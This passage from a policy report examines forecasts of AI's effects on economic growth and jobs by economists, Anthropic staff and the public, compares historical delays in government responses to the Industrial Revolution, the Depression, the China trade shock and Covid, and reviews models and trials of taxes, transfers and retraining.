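If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the economy to be about 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025, but median household income to be only 24% above its 2023 level. They may expect most of the gains to bypass middle-income households, or they may have extended each historical trend separately without checking that the resulting forecasts were consistent. The survey displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this pulled the answers towards historical trends.

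For a government preparing for bad outcomes, the spread of the forecasts matters as much as the medians. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth in 2050 is 1% to 7%. Their pooled answers give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work by then. In today's population, a drop to 45% would mean nearly 50 million fewer people in the workforce.

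The sample is also limited. About 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists were among the famous ones they had hoped to include. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in people's interest in the subject.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

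Karger and colleagues separated economists' disagreement about how good AI will get from their disagreement about what very good AI would do to growth. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16% of the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, and disagreement about AI's progress for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

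The three scenarios may exaggerate this result. Someone who expects AI progress that barely qualifies as rapid has to choose the same scenario as someone who expects far faster progress, so a disagreement about AI can look like one about economics. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the same format because it has no option for "none of these". The 39% for slow progress therefore includes the views of people who expect even less progress than the slow scenario describes.

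Some economists combine very high expectations of AI with modest ones for growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with predictions from the AI industry, such as Amodei's forecast of 10% to 15% growth and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's suggestion that people should plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

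Economists sound much more alarmed in public statements than in numerical forecasts. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes as a call for urgent preparation. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), there were soon nearly 2,000 signatories, including Paul Krugman, Tyler Cowen and Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama. But the statement claims that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and forecasts 2.5% growth could sign it without contradiction.

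A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal published Furman's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). According to MIT's notice of the article (2026), the panel had 16 economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. A panel like this is useful for finding arguments, but 16 people chosen for their prominence can't show how common each view is in the profession.

### Dates for AI that outperforms professionals

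In April and May 2026, the institute also asked its standing panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel's agreement could come some time after such AI first exists.

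The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

The much-quoted 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that this AI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' numbers imply roughly a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% only in the late 2050s. The early date may matter more for policy than the median. A government that takes seven years to act would have to start by 2032 to be ready by 2039, when there would be a 20% chance that this AI had already arrived. The definition of this AI excludes physical work, so even after it arrives, the weak-links models could still produce ordinary growth alongside large losses for office workers.

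These dates may well be too late, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. By September 2026, Moll and Imas could already point to OpenAI's solution of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This doesn't refute the forecast, but few people who gave that answer can have expected a solution within only a year.

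AI also nearly reached the level forecast by the 2026 panel while the survey was still open. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The starting point in April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

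All of these errors were about what AI can do, but the cautious growth forecasts have held up better so far. Output in American private business grew by 2.6% over the latest year. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

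People who build AI expect a much shorter transition. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

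박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults from an online panel. It also reports that when the researchers ran each person's answers through an economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. The staff figure exceeds the 15% growth in the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model. In that scenario, the labour share also falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

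The 5.4% and 17.1% figures come from a model that converts the time people expect AI to save them at work into GDP growth, based on the model's assumptions. No respondent forecast those rates. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for a growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4% a year up to 2030. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from the method, because people can believe that AI will save them a lot of time at work without working out what this would do to GDP.

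The same difference in method may explain why the two surveys found different sources of disagreement. In Anthropic's data, staff and ordinary workers who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to share a view of the labour market but differ about AI. Karger and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but they compared economists with one another, while Anthropic compared two groups with very different experience of the technology. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth between the groups.

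Staff may be better informed about what is coming, but they also chose to work at an AI company and benefit if it succeeds. The public figures are limited because they exclude adults who answered "don't know" (12% to 21%, depending on the question), an option staff did not have. The public results were stable when the researchers repeated the survey in September, with implied growth at 5.6%, although the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

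### What the public fears and what it wants done

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 American adults in October 2026. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who doubted it would create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30 points. In a survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

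Some poll questions make job losses from AI sound more common than they are. Berkowitz also cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If just one person in 200 had lost a job this way, and everyone knew 60 people well enough to hear about it, about 26% would know someone who had. The survey is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs have been lost, though it may be a good measure of how visible the losses are, which matters in politics.

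Karger and colleagues asked economists and the public about specific remedies, stating the cost of each. The table shows the share who would introduce each remedy unchanged or with only minor changes.

| Policy | How the question described it | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years, from a small payroll tax | 72% | 79% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months, from higher employer payroll taxes | 62% | 64% |
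| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% value-added tax | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on computing | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI electricity users, paid out to consumers | 31% | 55% |
| Job guarantee | A federal job at $15 an hour or more, from a 0.5% value-added tax | 14% | 57% |

The public supports almost every policy on the list, while economists prefer help aimed at people who have lost their jobs. The two groups' forecasts for growth and employment are quite similar, so different expectations can't explain much of this gap. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, by 2 points in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1 point for retraining. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study puts one point at about 2.8 million people. Economists' objections to a job guarantee must therefore be about something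 other than its effect on participation, for instance its cost or the kind of jobs a government would create.

The policies came with different taxes, which makes it hard to compare support for them. The public may have preferred a job guarantee to a basic income because people prefer work to cash, or because the question attached a 0.5% tax to the job guarantee and a 15% tax to the basic income. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the answers. If shops passed the whole 15% tax on to customers, any adult who spent less than $80,000 a year before tax would come out ahead with a basic income, yet fewer than half of the public favoured it. Thirty percent opposed it and the rest were unsure, so a campaign on either side could change the result.

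Small differences among the economists mean very little because the sample was only 69. For example, 38.2% opposed a basic income and 37.4% supported it, a gap of less than one person. The 43-point gap between economists and the public on the job guarantee is far too large to be sampling error.

Although 57% of the public wanted a job guarantee, the median economist put the chance of the United States adopting one by the end of 2026 at under 1%, and gave a basic income similar odds. Respondents in every group thought rapid AI progress would raise those odds in the long run, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. Others thought Congress wouldn't act soon because AI hadn't yet caused enough disruption. If they're right, help will start only after many people have lost their jobs.

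## The historical record: how fast governments answered earlier shocks

Governments that acted only after a shock had hurt workers took between a month and about a century to help them. Americans waited a month for help during the Covid pandemic, but after the crash of 1929 they waited ten years for the first monthly Social Security cheque. In Britain, nearly everyone who had worked through the worst years of the Industrial Revolution had died by the time the state paid its first pension. Most Americans who lost their jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 never received aid designed for workers in their position.

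### Britain: output grew and wages hardly did

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) named the British episode after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and average real wages by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830, average wages didn't grow at all in Allen's figures. The labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the capital share rose from 20% to over 40%.

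The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. By 1900 the labour share had returned to its starting level.

Allen explains both halves with one model. New machines raised the rate of profit from near 10% to over 20%. Owners did the saving, so higher profits paid for more mills and machines. But building up enough capital for the new technology took decades, and workers gained little until then. Berg and colleagues' robot model, in which owners also do all the saving, produces the same long delay before workers gain.

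In this account, investment ended the pause and redistribution played no part. Building more mills raised wages because each one needed workers, but investment in AI may not have the same effect.

### How much of the pause is real?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that better data remove much of the pause in wage growth. He estimates that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Estimates of wage growth over the same years vary far more. Charles Feinstein's index gives 12%, and using Allen's cost-of-living index raises that to 18%. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses the pay of men on annual contracts, because daily wages are a poor guide to yearly income unless we know how many days people worked. Its series gives 35%. Gregory Clark's gives 46.5%, which would mean that wages grew faster than output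 and there was no pause.

Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic ones. Crafts keeps Allen's earnings data but reaches a different conclusion about the labour share because he measures wages against two sets of prices: the prices of what workers buy, which affect their living standards, and the prices of what they produce, which affect the labour share. The two diverged because British factories were making cloth ever more cheaply, while their workers spent much of their pay on food and rent.

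| Change between 1800 and 1830, in Crafts's figures | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +10% |
| Wages, measured against what workers bought | +5% |
| Wages, measured against what the country produced | +19% |
| Labour share | from 55.8% to 60.7% |

An official who watched only the labour share would have thought workers were doing well, although their pay bought just 5% more after thirty years. AI could have a similar effect if it makes software almost free while rents keep rising. The labour share might then hold steady, and any payment triggered by a fall in it would never start.

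Crafts finds that industrialists' profits grew at the expense of landlords, whose share of income fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. He also points out that Britain's population was growing more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported. In that economy, such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result.

The argument has spread to AI policy. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the pessimistic version "at best contested". That is fair for the averages but not for the handloom weavers, and Crafts and the pessimists agree on what happened to them. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, and at first the weavers prospered. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their number from 37,000 in 1780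 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms arrived, and by 1830 weavers earned 75 pence again. By 1850 only 43,000 remained.

Crafts thinks it is misguided to treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830, and its largest contribution came nearly a century after James Watt's patent. AI is spreading much faster. The British case is therefore poor evidence of how quickly AI will hurt workers, though it is more useful for judging whether a government with plenty of time to respond will do so.

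### What Parliament did with the time

| Year | Law | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Reform Act | Gave many middle-class men the vote, but few workers |
| 1833 | Factory Act | Kept children under nine out of most textile mills and limited older children's hours |
| 1834 | New Poor Law | Aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief |
| 1846 | Repeal of the Corn Laws | Began removing tariffs that made food dearer |
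| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | Limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Gave many working men in towns the vote |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act | Extended this to the countryside, though about 40% of men and all women still had no vote |
| 1906 | School meals law | Let local authorities feed poor schoolchildren |
| 1908 | Old Age Pensions Act | Gave poor people over 70 up to five shillings a week |
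| 1911 | National Insurance Act | Insured most manual workers against sickness and some against unemployment |

Regulation came decades before income support. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but there was hardly any enforcement. The 1833 law worked better because it created a small professional inspectorate. By then, about half a century had passed since the first big mills opened, and owners finally had reason to obey.

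On income, Parliament at first made things worse. The old Poor Law had topped up low wages in many villages, and in 1834 a Parliament that few workers could vote for set out to abolish those payments. Landowners in an earlier Parliament had passed the Corn Laws to protect their own incomes by keeping grain prices high. Allen doubts that expensive food was the main cause of the pause in wage growth, but it must still have hurt people who lived on bread.

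A parliamentary committee heard evidence from the weavers in 1834 and 1835. Bills to set minimum pay rates for them failed, and in 1841 a royal commission advised against intervening. Parliament's failure was deciding not to act on a problem it had recognised.

Scholars disagree about why elites extended the vote, but Parliament did not create a state pension until 24 years after the Third Reform Act. Wages had long since recovered by then, so the pension is hard to count as an answer to the stagnation of 1800 to 1830. The state moved quickly once the pension became law in August 1908, and old people were collecting it at post offices in January 1909. Raising the taxes took longer because the House of Lords rejected the 1909 budget, which increased taxes on the rich partly to pay for pensions. The government needed an election before it could pass the budget in 1910.

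### The Depression: six years to a law, ten to a cheque

American unemployment passed 25% in the Depression, according to the Social Security Administration's *Pre-Social Security Period*. Total wages fell from $50 billion in 1929 to $30 billion in 1932, and national output fell from $105 billion to $55 billion. The wage share of output therefore rose from about 48% to 55% during one of the worst periods for American workers. As in Britain, the labour share alone would have been a poor warning of workers' hardship.

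The Depression was obvious even without statistics, but many politicians expected it to pass like an ordinary slump. President Hoover relied mainly on voluntary charity, which fell far short of what was needed. Large federal relief came only under his successor, Franklin Roosevelt. Social Welfare History Project's *Social Security* places the relief and public works programmes among the many laws Roosevelt got through in 1933, more than three years after the crash. Some of these programmes then worked very quickly. Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration in November 1933, and it was employing about four million people by January, before he closed it in the spring.

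Social Security took far longer to set up, but it still exists. Roosevelt announced his plan in June 1934 and appointed a committee, which designed the programme in barely six months, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Committee on Economic Security (CES)*. He signed the law on 14 August 1935. A Senate filibuster left the new agency without its own funding, so it borrowed money from other departments for its first months. The government then had to register over 30 million people through post offices and open a network of local offices. Workers started paying the tax in January 1937 but received only small lump sums until 31 January 1940, when the first monthly cheque, for $22.54, went to Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont.

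Monthly benefits began in 1940, two years ahead of the original schedule. DeWitt (2010), in *The Development of Social Security in America*, explains that Congress had planned to start them in 1942, partly so that the fund could build up reserves and workers could earn their entitlement. Much of the delay was therefore deliberate. A pension that depends on past contributions can't begin at once without a subsidy.

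Social Security at first covered only about half of the workforce, leaving out farm workers, domestic servants and the self-employed. Fuller's cheque stayed at $22.54 for ten years. By DeWitt's inflation figures, prices rose by about 70% in that time, so the average increase of 77% that Congress passed in 1950 did little more than restore the original value of benefits. Until 1951, the average Social Security pension was smaller than the average welfare payment to the elderly. Most workers could not count on a pension until more than twenty years after the crash.

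Social Security took much longer to arrive if the count starts with the problem it was meant to solve. DeWitt argues that the Depression triggered the programme but wasn't the reason for it. Since the nineteenth century, industrial workers in cities had been growing old without farms or large families to support them. Germany introduced old-age insurance in 1889, and an American economist published a book recommending social insurance in 1910. Thirty states had some form of old-age pension by 1935, but these pensions reached only about 3% of the elderly.

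For decades the federal government did very little about a gradual problem with a known solution, but after the whole economy collapsed, it passed a law in under six years. The long discussion beforehand allowed the committee to work so fast, because its members could study more than twenty foreign systems and hire people who already understood them. A government that prepared for AI now might similarly save years later, even if it couldn't pass any laws yet.

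### Chinese imports: a policy older than the shock

The China shock should have been easier to address because a program to help displaced workers was already law. Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to offer retraining and income support to people who lose their jobs to imports. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) traces the proposal to the head of the steelworkers' union in 1954, and it became law as part of a bargain to win unions' support for freer trade.

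The main upheaval from the China trade shock came in the early 2000s, after the United States made China's normal trade status permanent and China joined the World Trade Organization, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). Economists were slow to see how much harm it was doing because they had assumed that workers would move to other industries and places, spreading the losses thinly across the country. That view began to change when *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) compared local labour markets that faced more and less Chinese competition, but by then the shock had already peaked. Many growth models of AI still make a similar assumption, that displaced workers move straight to another task.

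Chinese import competition eliminated 982,000 US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to an estimate reported by the Cato Institute. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that this competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but employment in the places it hit was still lower in 2019. Over the whole period, it reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. About 86% of that loss was a fall in total employment, so few people found other work locally. Apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39, hardly anyone moved away.

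These estimates compare places with one another, so they can't show directly what happened to the country as a whole. They also look smaller in *You Autor Know*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which compares a very heavily hit area with a typical one and puts the difference at about 900 jobs, or one in 22 manufacturing workers. A loss that size can ruin a neighbourhood but barely show in national statistics.

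Government payments replaced little of the wages lost to Chinese imports. The published version of *The China Syndrome* shows annual wages falling by $549 per working-age adult for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Government payments of all kinds rose by $58 per resident, of which Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed for the purpose, contributed 23 cents. The wage and payment figures use different populations, but if about two thirds of residents are of working age, all the payments together replaced roughly a sixth of the lost wages, and Trade Adjustment Assistance replaced about six cents in every $100. Disability insurance paid out 36 times as much as that programme. It became an unplanned form of trade adjustment, and it mostly supports people who have stopped working.

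One reason is that the programme helped only people who could show they had lost their jobs because of trade. A group of workers had to petition the Labor Department and wait for an investigator to rule on the cause. Autor and colleagues see no good reason for this condition, since losing a job presumably does the same harm whether the cause is imports, technology or regulation. Proving that AI was responsible would be even harder, because while imports leave customs records, a company that stops hiring junior programmers may have several reasons and need not disclose them.

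It is unclear whether those who did get help benefited. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) summarised the official evaluation in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*. Participants were still earning less than similar unemployed workers four years later. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen (2013) concluded that the programme was ineffective and costly. But people lose earnings while they train, which can take up to two years, and four years isn't long to make up the loss. Those who enrol may also have worse prospects to begin with.

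*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2022) avoids both problems. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more of them than others. Hyman used records covering 300,000 people to compare workers whose petitions went to more and less lenient investigators. Approval raised total earnings over ten years by $50,000, though the yearly gain had faded by the end of the decade. This is the stronger study, so the programme probably did help the people it reached, but it reached very few.

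Congress had written an expiry date into the law governing Trade Adjustment Assistance, and from 1 July 2022 the government could no longer approve new groups of workers for the programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains. Supporters hoped to revive it in that summer's bill to subsidise chip factories, but HuffPost reported that the likely final version left it out. Workers kept applying. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2024) reports that 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting investigation by December 2024, though the law no longer allowed the department to investigate them.

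In the trade models that Autor and colleagues review, trade with China made Americans about 0.2% richer on average, so the winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead. If that estimate is right, areas with a third of the population ended up worse off. Even if cheaper goods were worth 1.25% of income, areas with 6.3% of the population lost. Economists had long known that such compensation was possible, but for twenty years it mostly didn't happen. This is a reason to doubt that a larger economy will by itself solve the problem of sharing AI's gains.

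The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) applies this history to AI and sets out three principles for helping displaced workers: commitment, speed and agency. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a forty-year head start but still fell short on commitment, because Congress never funded it on the scale of the losses and eventually let it lapse.

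### Covid: two weeks from law to payment

The response to Covid was much faster. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The Senate passed the CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to none, and it became law on 27 March. The first payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, reached bank accounts around 11 April. Further rounds of payments followed in December 2020 and March 2021, and each began arriving within days of its bill becoming law.

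Poverty fell during the worst collapse in employment since the 1930s. The Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits, dropped from nearly 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021. The bureau's official measure, which excludes the direct payments, rose. Those payments alone kept over 11 million people out of poverty in 2020.

Most of the larger benefits soon ended. An extra $600 a week for the unemployed ran out at the end of July 2020, and Congress took five months to agree on a smaller replacement, which expired in September 2021. Monthly payments to parents began in July 2021 and expired that December because too few senators wanted to extend them. Those payments and the one-off payments to nearly everyone had helped lower child poverty to 5.2% in 2021. In 2022 it rose to 12.4%, and the overall poverty rate went back up to the same level.

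Several things made such a fast response possible. Everyone could see the shock, and it struck every state in the same few weeks. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April. Governments had closed many of the businesses themselves, so nobody disputed what had caused the losses, and few people suspected the unemployed were to blame. Most politicians also expected the emergency to be short, which made it easier to vote for large sums.

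The tax office already had bank details for millions of people because it sends them refunds. Help came late where such systems were missing or old. People who didn't file tax returns often waited months. Many states' unemployment computers couldn't calculate a fixed percentage of each person's previous pay, so Congress chose a flat $600. Most recipients got more than they had earned at work, and opponents used this to argue against renewing the benefit.

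The government could also borrow cheaply, at under 1% for ten years, so each extra $1 trillion of debt cost less than $10 billion a year in interest. At 2025 rates, which were above 4%, it would have cost over $40 billion a year.

Gradual automation has few of these features. Even heavy job losses among young people in exposed occupations would barely move the unemployment rate, whereas it rose by more than 11 points in the spring of 2020. Losses would begin in some occupations and not reach others for years. Economists would dispute the cause, as they already do. A government also could not rely on borrowing to cover the cost. American Covid relief totalled about $5 trillion, somewhat less than a quarter of one year's GDP. The earlier example, in which the labour share falls to 45% without faster growth, requires 15% of GDP every year. Spending would exceed the Covid total before the end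 of the second year and would have to continue after that.

The payment systems are the exception, because a government can build them before it needs them. It could keep bank details for every adult and replace the computer systems that couldn't calculate a percentage, without first settling how fast AI will progress or who should pay.

Help that arrived quickly has tended to be temporary. The Civil Works Administration and the Covid benefits started within weeks and ended within two years, while the British pension and Social Security took years to establish and survived. Four episodes are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that governments can borrow to fund emergency relief and a broad sense of crisis builds support for it, whereas a permanent programme needs a permanent tax, which always meets opposition. Falling demand for human work would be a permanent problem,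 so it would need the kind of programme that has been slow to establish. In its early years, it would probably also lack the kind of shock that has made governments act quickly.

A long transition may therefore help less than expected. If AI takes jobs over forty years, governments have more time to respond, but each year's losses may resemble those of the weavers or the furniture towns. A sudden collapse in wages, as in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios, would do much more damage in a short time, but it would also be far more likely to prompt a response like the one in 2020.

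The lags in the table run from when workers started to lose out until help first reached them. The dates of recognition are the least certain, because weavers and laid-off factory workers understood what was happening to them long before any committee or economist did.

| Shock and response | Harm began | Officials or economists recognised it | Law changed | Workers felt the effect | Total lag | Did it last? |
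|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, children's factory hours | 1780s | By 1802 | 1833, after weak laws in 1802 and 1819 | Mid-1830s | About 50 years | Yes, with stricter laws later |
| Britain, income support | About 1800 | 1830s and 1840s | 1908 | 1909 | Over 100 years | Yes |
| Britain, handloom weavers | After 1805 | By 1834 | Never | Never | No response | No |
| US Depression, emergency relief | 1929 | By 1932 | 1933 | 1933 | Under 4 years | No, mostly temporary |
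| US Depression, Social Security | 1929 | By 1934 | 1935 | January 1940 | About 10 years | Yes, and Congress expanded it from 1950 |
| Chinese imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance | About 2001 | 2012 | 1962, before the shock | A small minority got help | No adequate response | No, it lapsed in 2022 |
| Covid relief | March 2020 | March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | Mid-April 2020 | About a month | No, the larger benefits ended by December 2021 |

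## Taxes, transfers and public ownership: what models and trials show

A permanent programme for workers needs funding that will last even as wages, the main tax base today, shrink relative to the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals across three stages: AI as a tool, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them. Some of the taxes they examine reduce inequality at first but later stop working because the income being taxed has almost disappeared.

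### The scarce input gets the income

In their framework, output (Y) depends on physical capital (K) and on cognitive work, which people (H) or AI software (AI) can supply:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Physical capital includes computer chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. It complements cognitive work, since production needs both instructions and a machine or a body to carry them out. The stages differ in how far software can replace people in G.

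While AI is a tool, the tasks that people do limit output, so software's share of income shrinks towards zero as software becomes plentiful. If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, software may earn a great deal for a while, but its share still shrinks towards zero eventually. After full automation, production no longer needs human labour. Software can run on every available chip, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners' share of income approaches 100%.

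Capital's share of income could rise fast. Suppose it starts at 40% and the elasticity of substitution between hardware and cognitive work is 0.5. Capital's share then rises to 87% if cognitive work becomes ten times as abundant relative to hardware, and to 98.5% if it becomes a hundred times as abundant.

The result holds only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the shares would settle before hardware received everything. A company without serious competitors might also keep charging a high price for software that costs almost nothing to copy.

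The table gives their conclusions, assuming that the government pays out the revenue from each tax equally. Universal basic capital (UBC) means giving everyone a stake in income-earning assets, and a token tax is a tax on the units of text or data that AI models process.

| Policy | Some essential tasks still need people | Machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Makes both ownership and income more equal | Still does both |
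| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Makes income more equal, but ownership stays concentrated | Still does so |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Same as a capital tax | Same as a capital tax |
| Tax on land or energy | Weaker effect on income | Weaker effect on income |
| Tax on consumption | Weaker effect on income | Weaker effect on income |
| Token tax | Helps at first, then fades | No lasting effect |

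Whether a basic income reduces inequality depends partly on how inequality is measured. Growiec and colleagues call it neutral unless the tax that funds it redistributes, because an equal payment leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged. If one person earns $20,000 and another $100,000, paying each $12,000 leaves the gap at $80,000 but cuts the ratio of their incomes from 5 to 3.5.

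The framework can rank policies by their effect on inequality. It can't show how much output a country would give up by adopting one, because by design it leaves out how people decide to save and invest.

### AI as a tool: helping people change jobs

In the early stage, most people who lose a job to AI could do another job if they can get one. Economists and the public both favour retraining, but randomised trials of it have had mixed results.

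*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the main federal employment programme in the United States. The trial randomly assigned more than 30,000 people in 28 areas to different levels of help. Individual help from staff raised earnings. Also offering access to training funds didn't raise them further within 30 months, though many people without that access found training elsewhere, which weakens the comparison.

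Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-paid workers. Earnings gains ranged from a little over a tenth to more than a third, largely because participants moved into better-paid industries and occupations. These programmes screen applicants and turn many away, so a government couldn't count on the same gains if it trained everyone who lost a job. Some also prepare people for work that is exposed to AI, such as IT support.

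The most direct evidence on AI comes from an observational study rather than a randomised trial. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 1.6 million periods of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar workers who had only received help with their job search. Workers from the occupations most exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, which would inflate all these estimated gains.

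The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Training may therefore help least when AI has displaced many people at once. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) offers similar evidence from France, though it studied help with job searches rather than training. The experiment randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers who received help, from none to all, across 235 local labour markets. After eight months, those who had received help were more likely to have a stable job. But some of this gain came at the expense of job seekers who hadn't received help, especially where work was scarce, and it didn't last. A trial that only compares people who received help with people who didn't would count jobs taken from others as gains.

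Wage insurance is an alternative that doesn't require guessing which skills will be useful. It pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Cheng and Schaal cite an estimate that the American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. They also credit Germany's short-time work scheme, which tops up the pay of people whose hours are cut, with preventing a rise in unemployment in 2008. That scheme suits a temporary slump, but if AI has permanently taken over half of someone's tasks, the government would have to top up that person's pay until retirement.

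### Partial automation: slowing it down for a time

A government can also tax machines as they take over whole occupations, to give workers more time to move to other occupations. Economists who have calculated the best rate get low figures, and in most of their results the tax is temporary.

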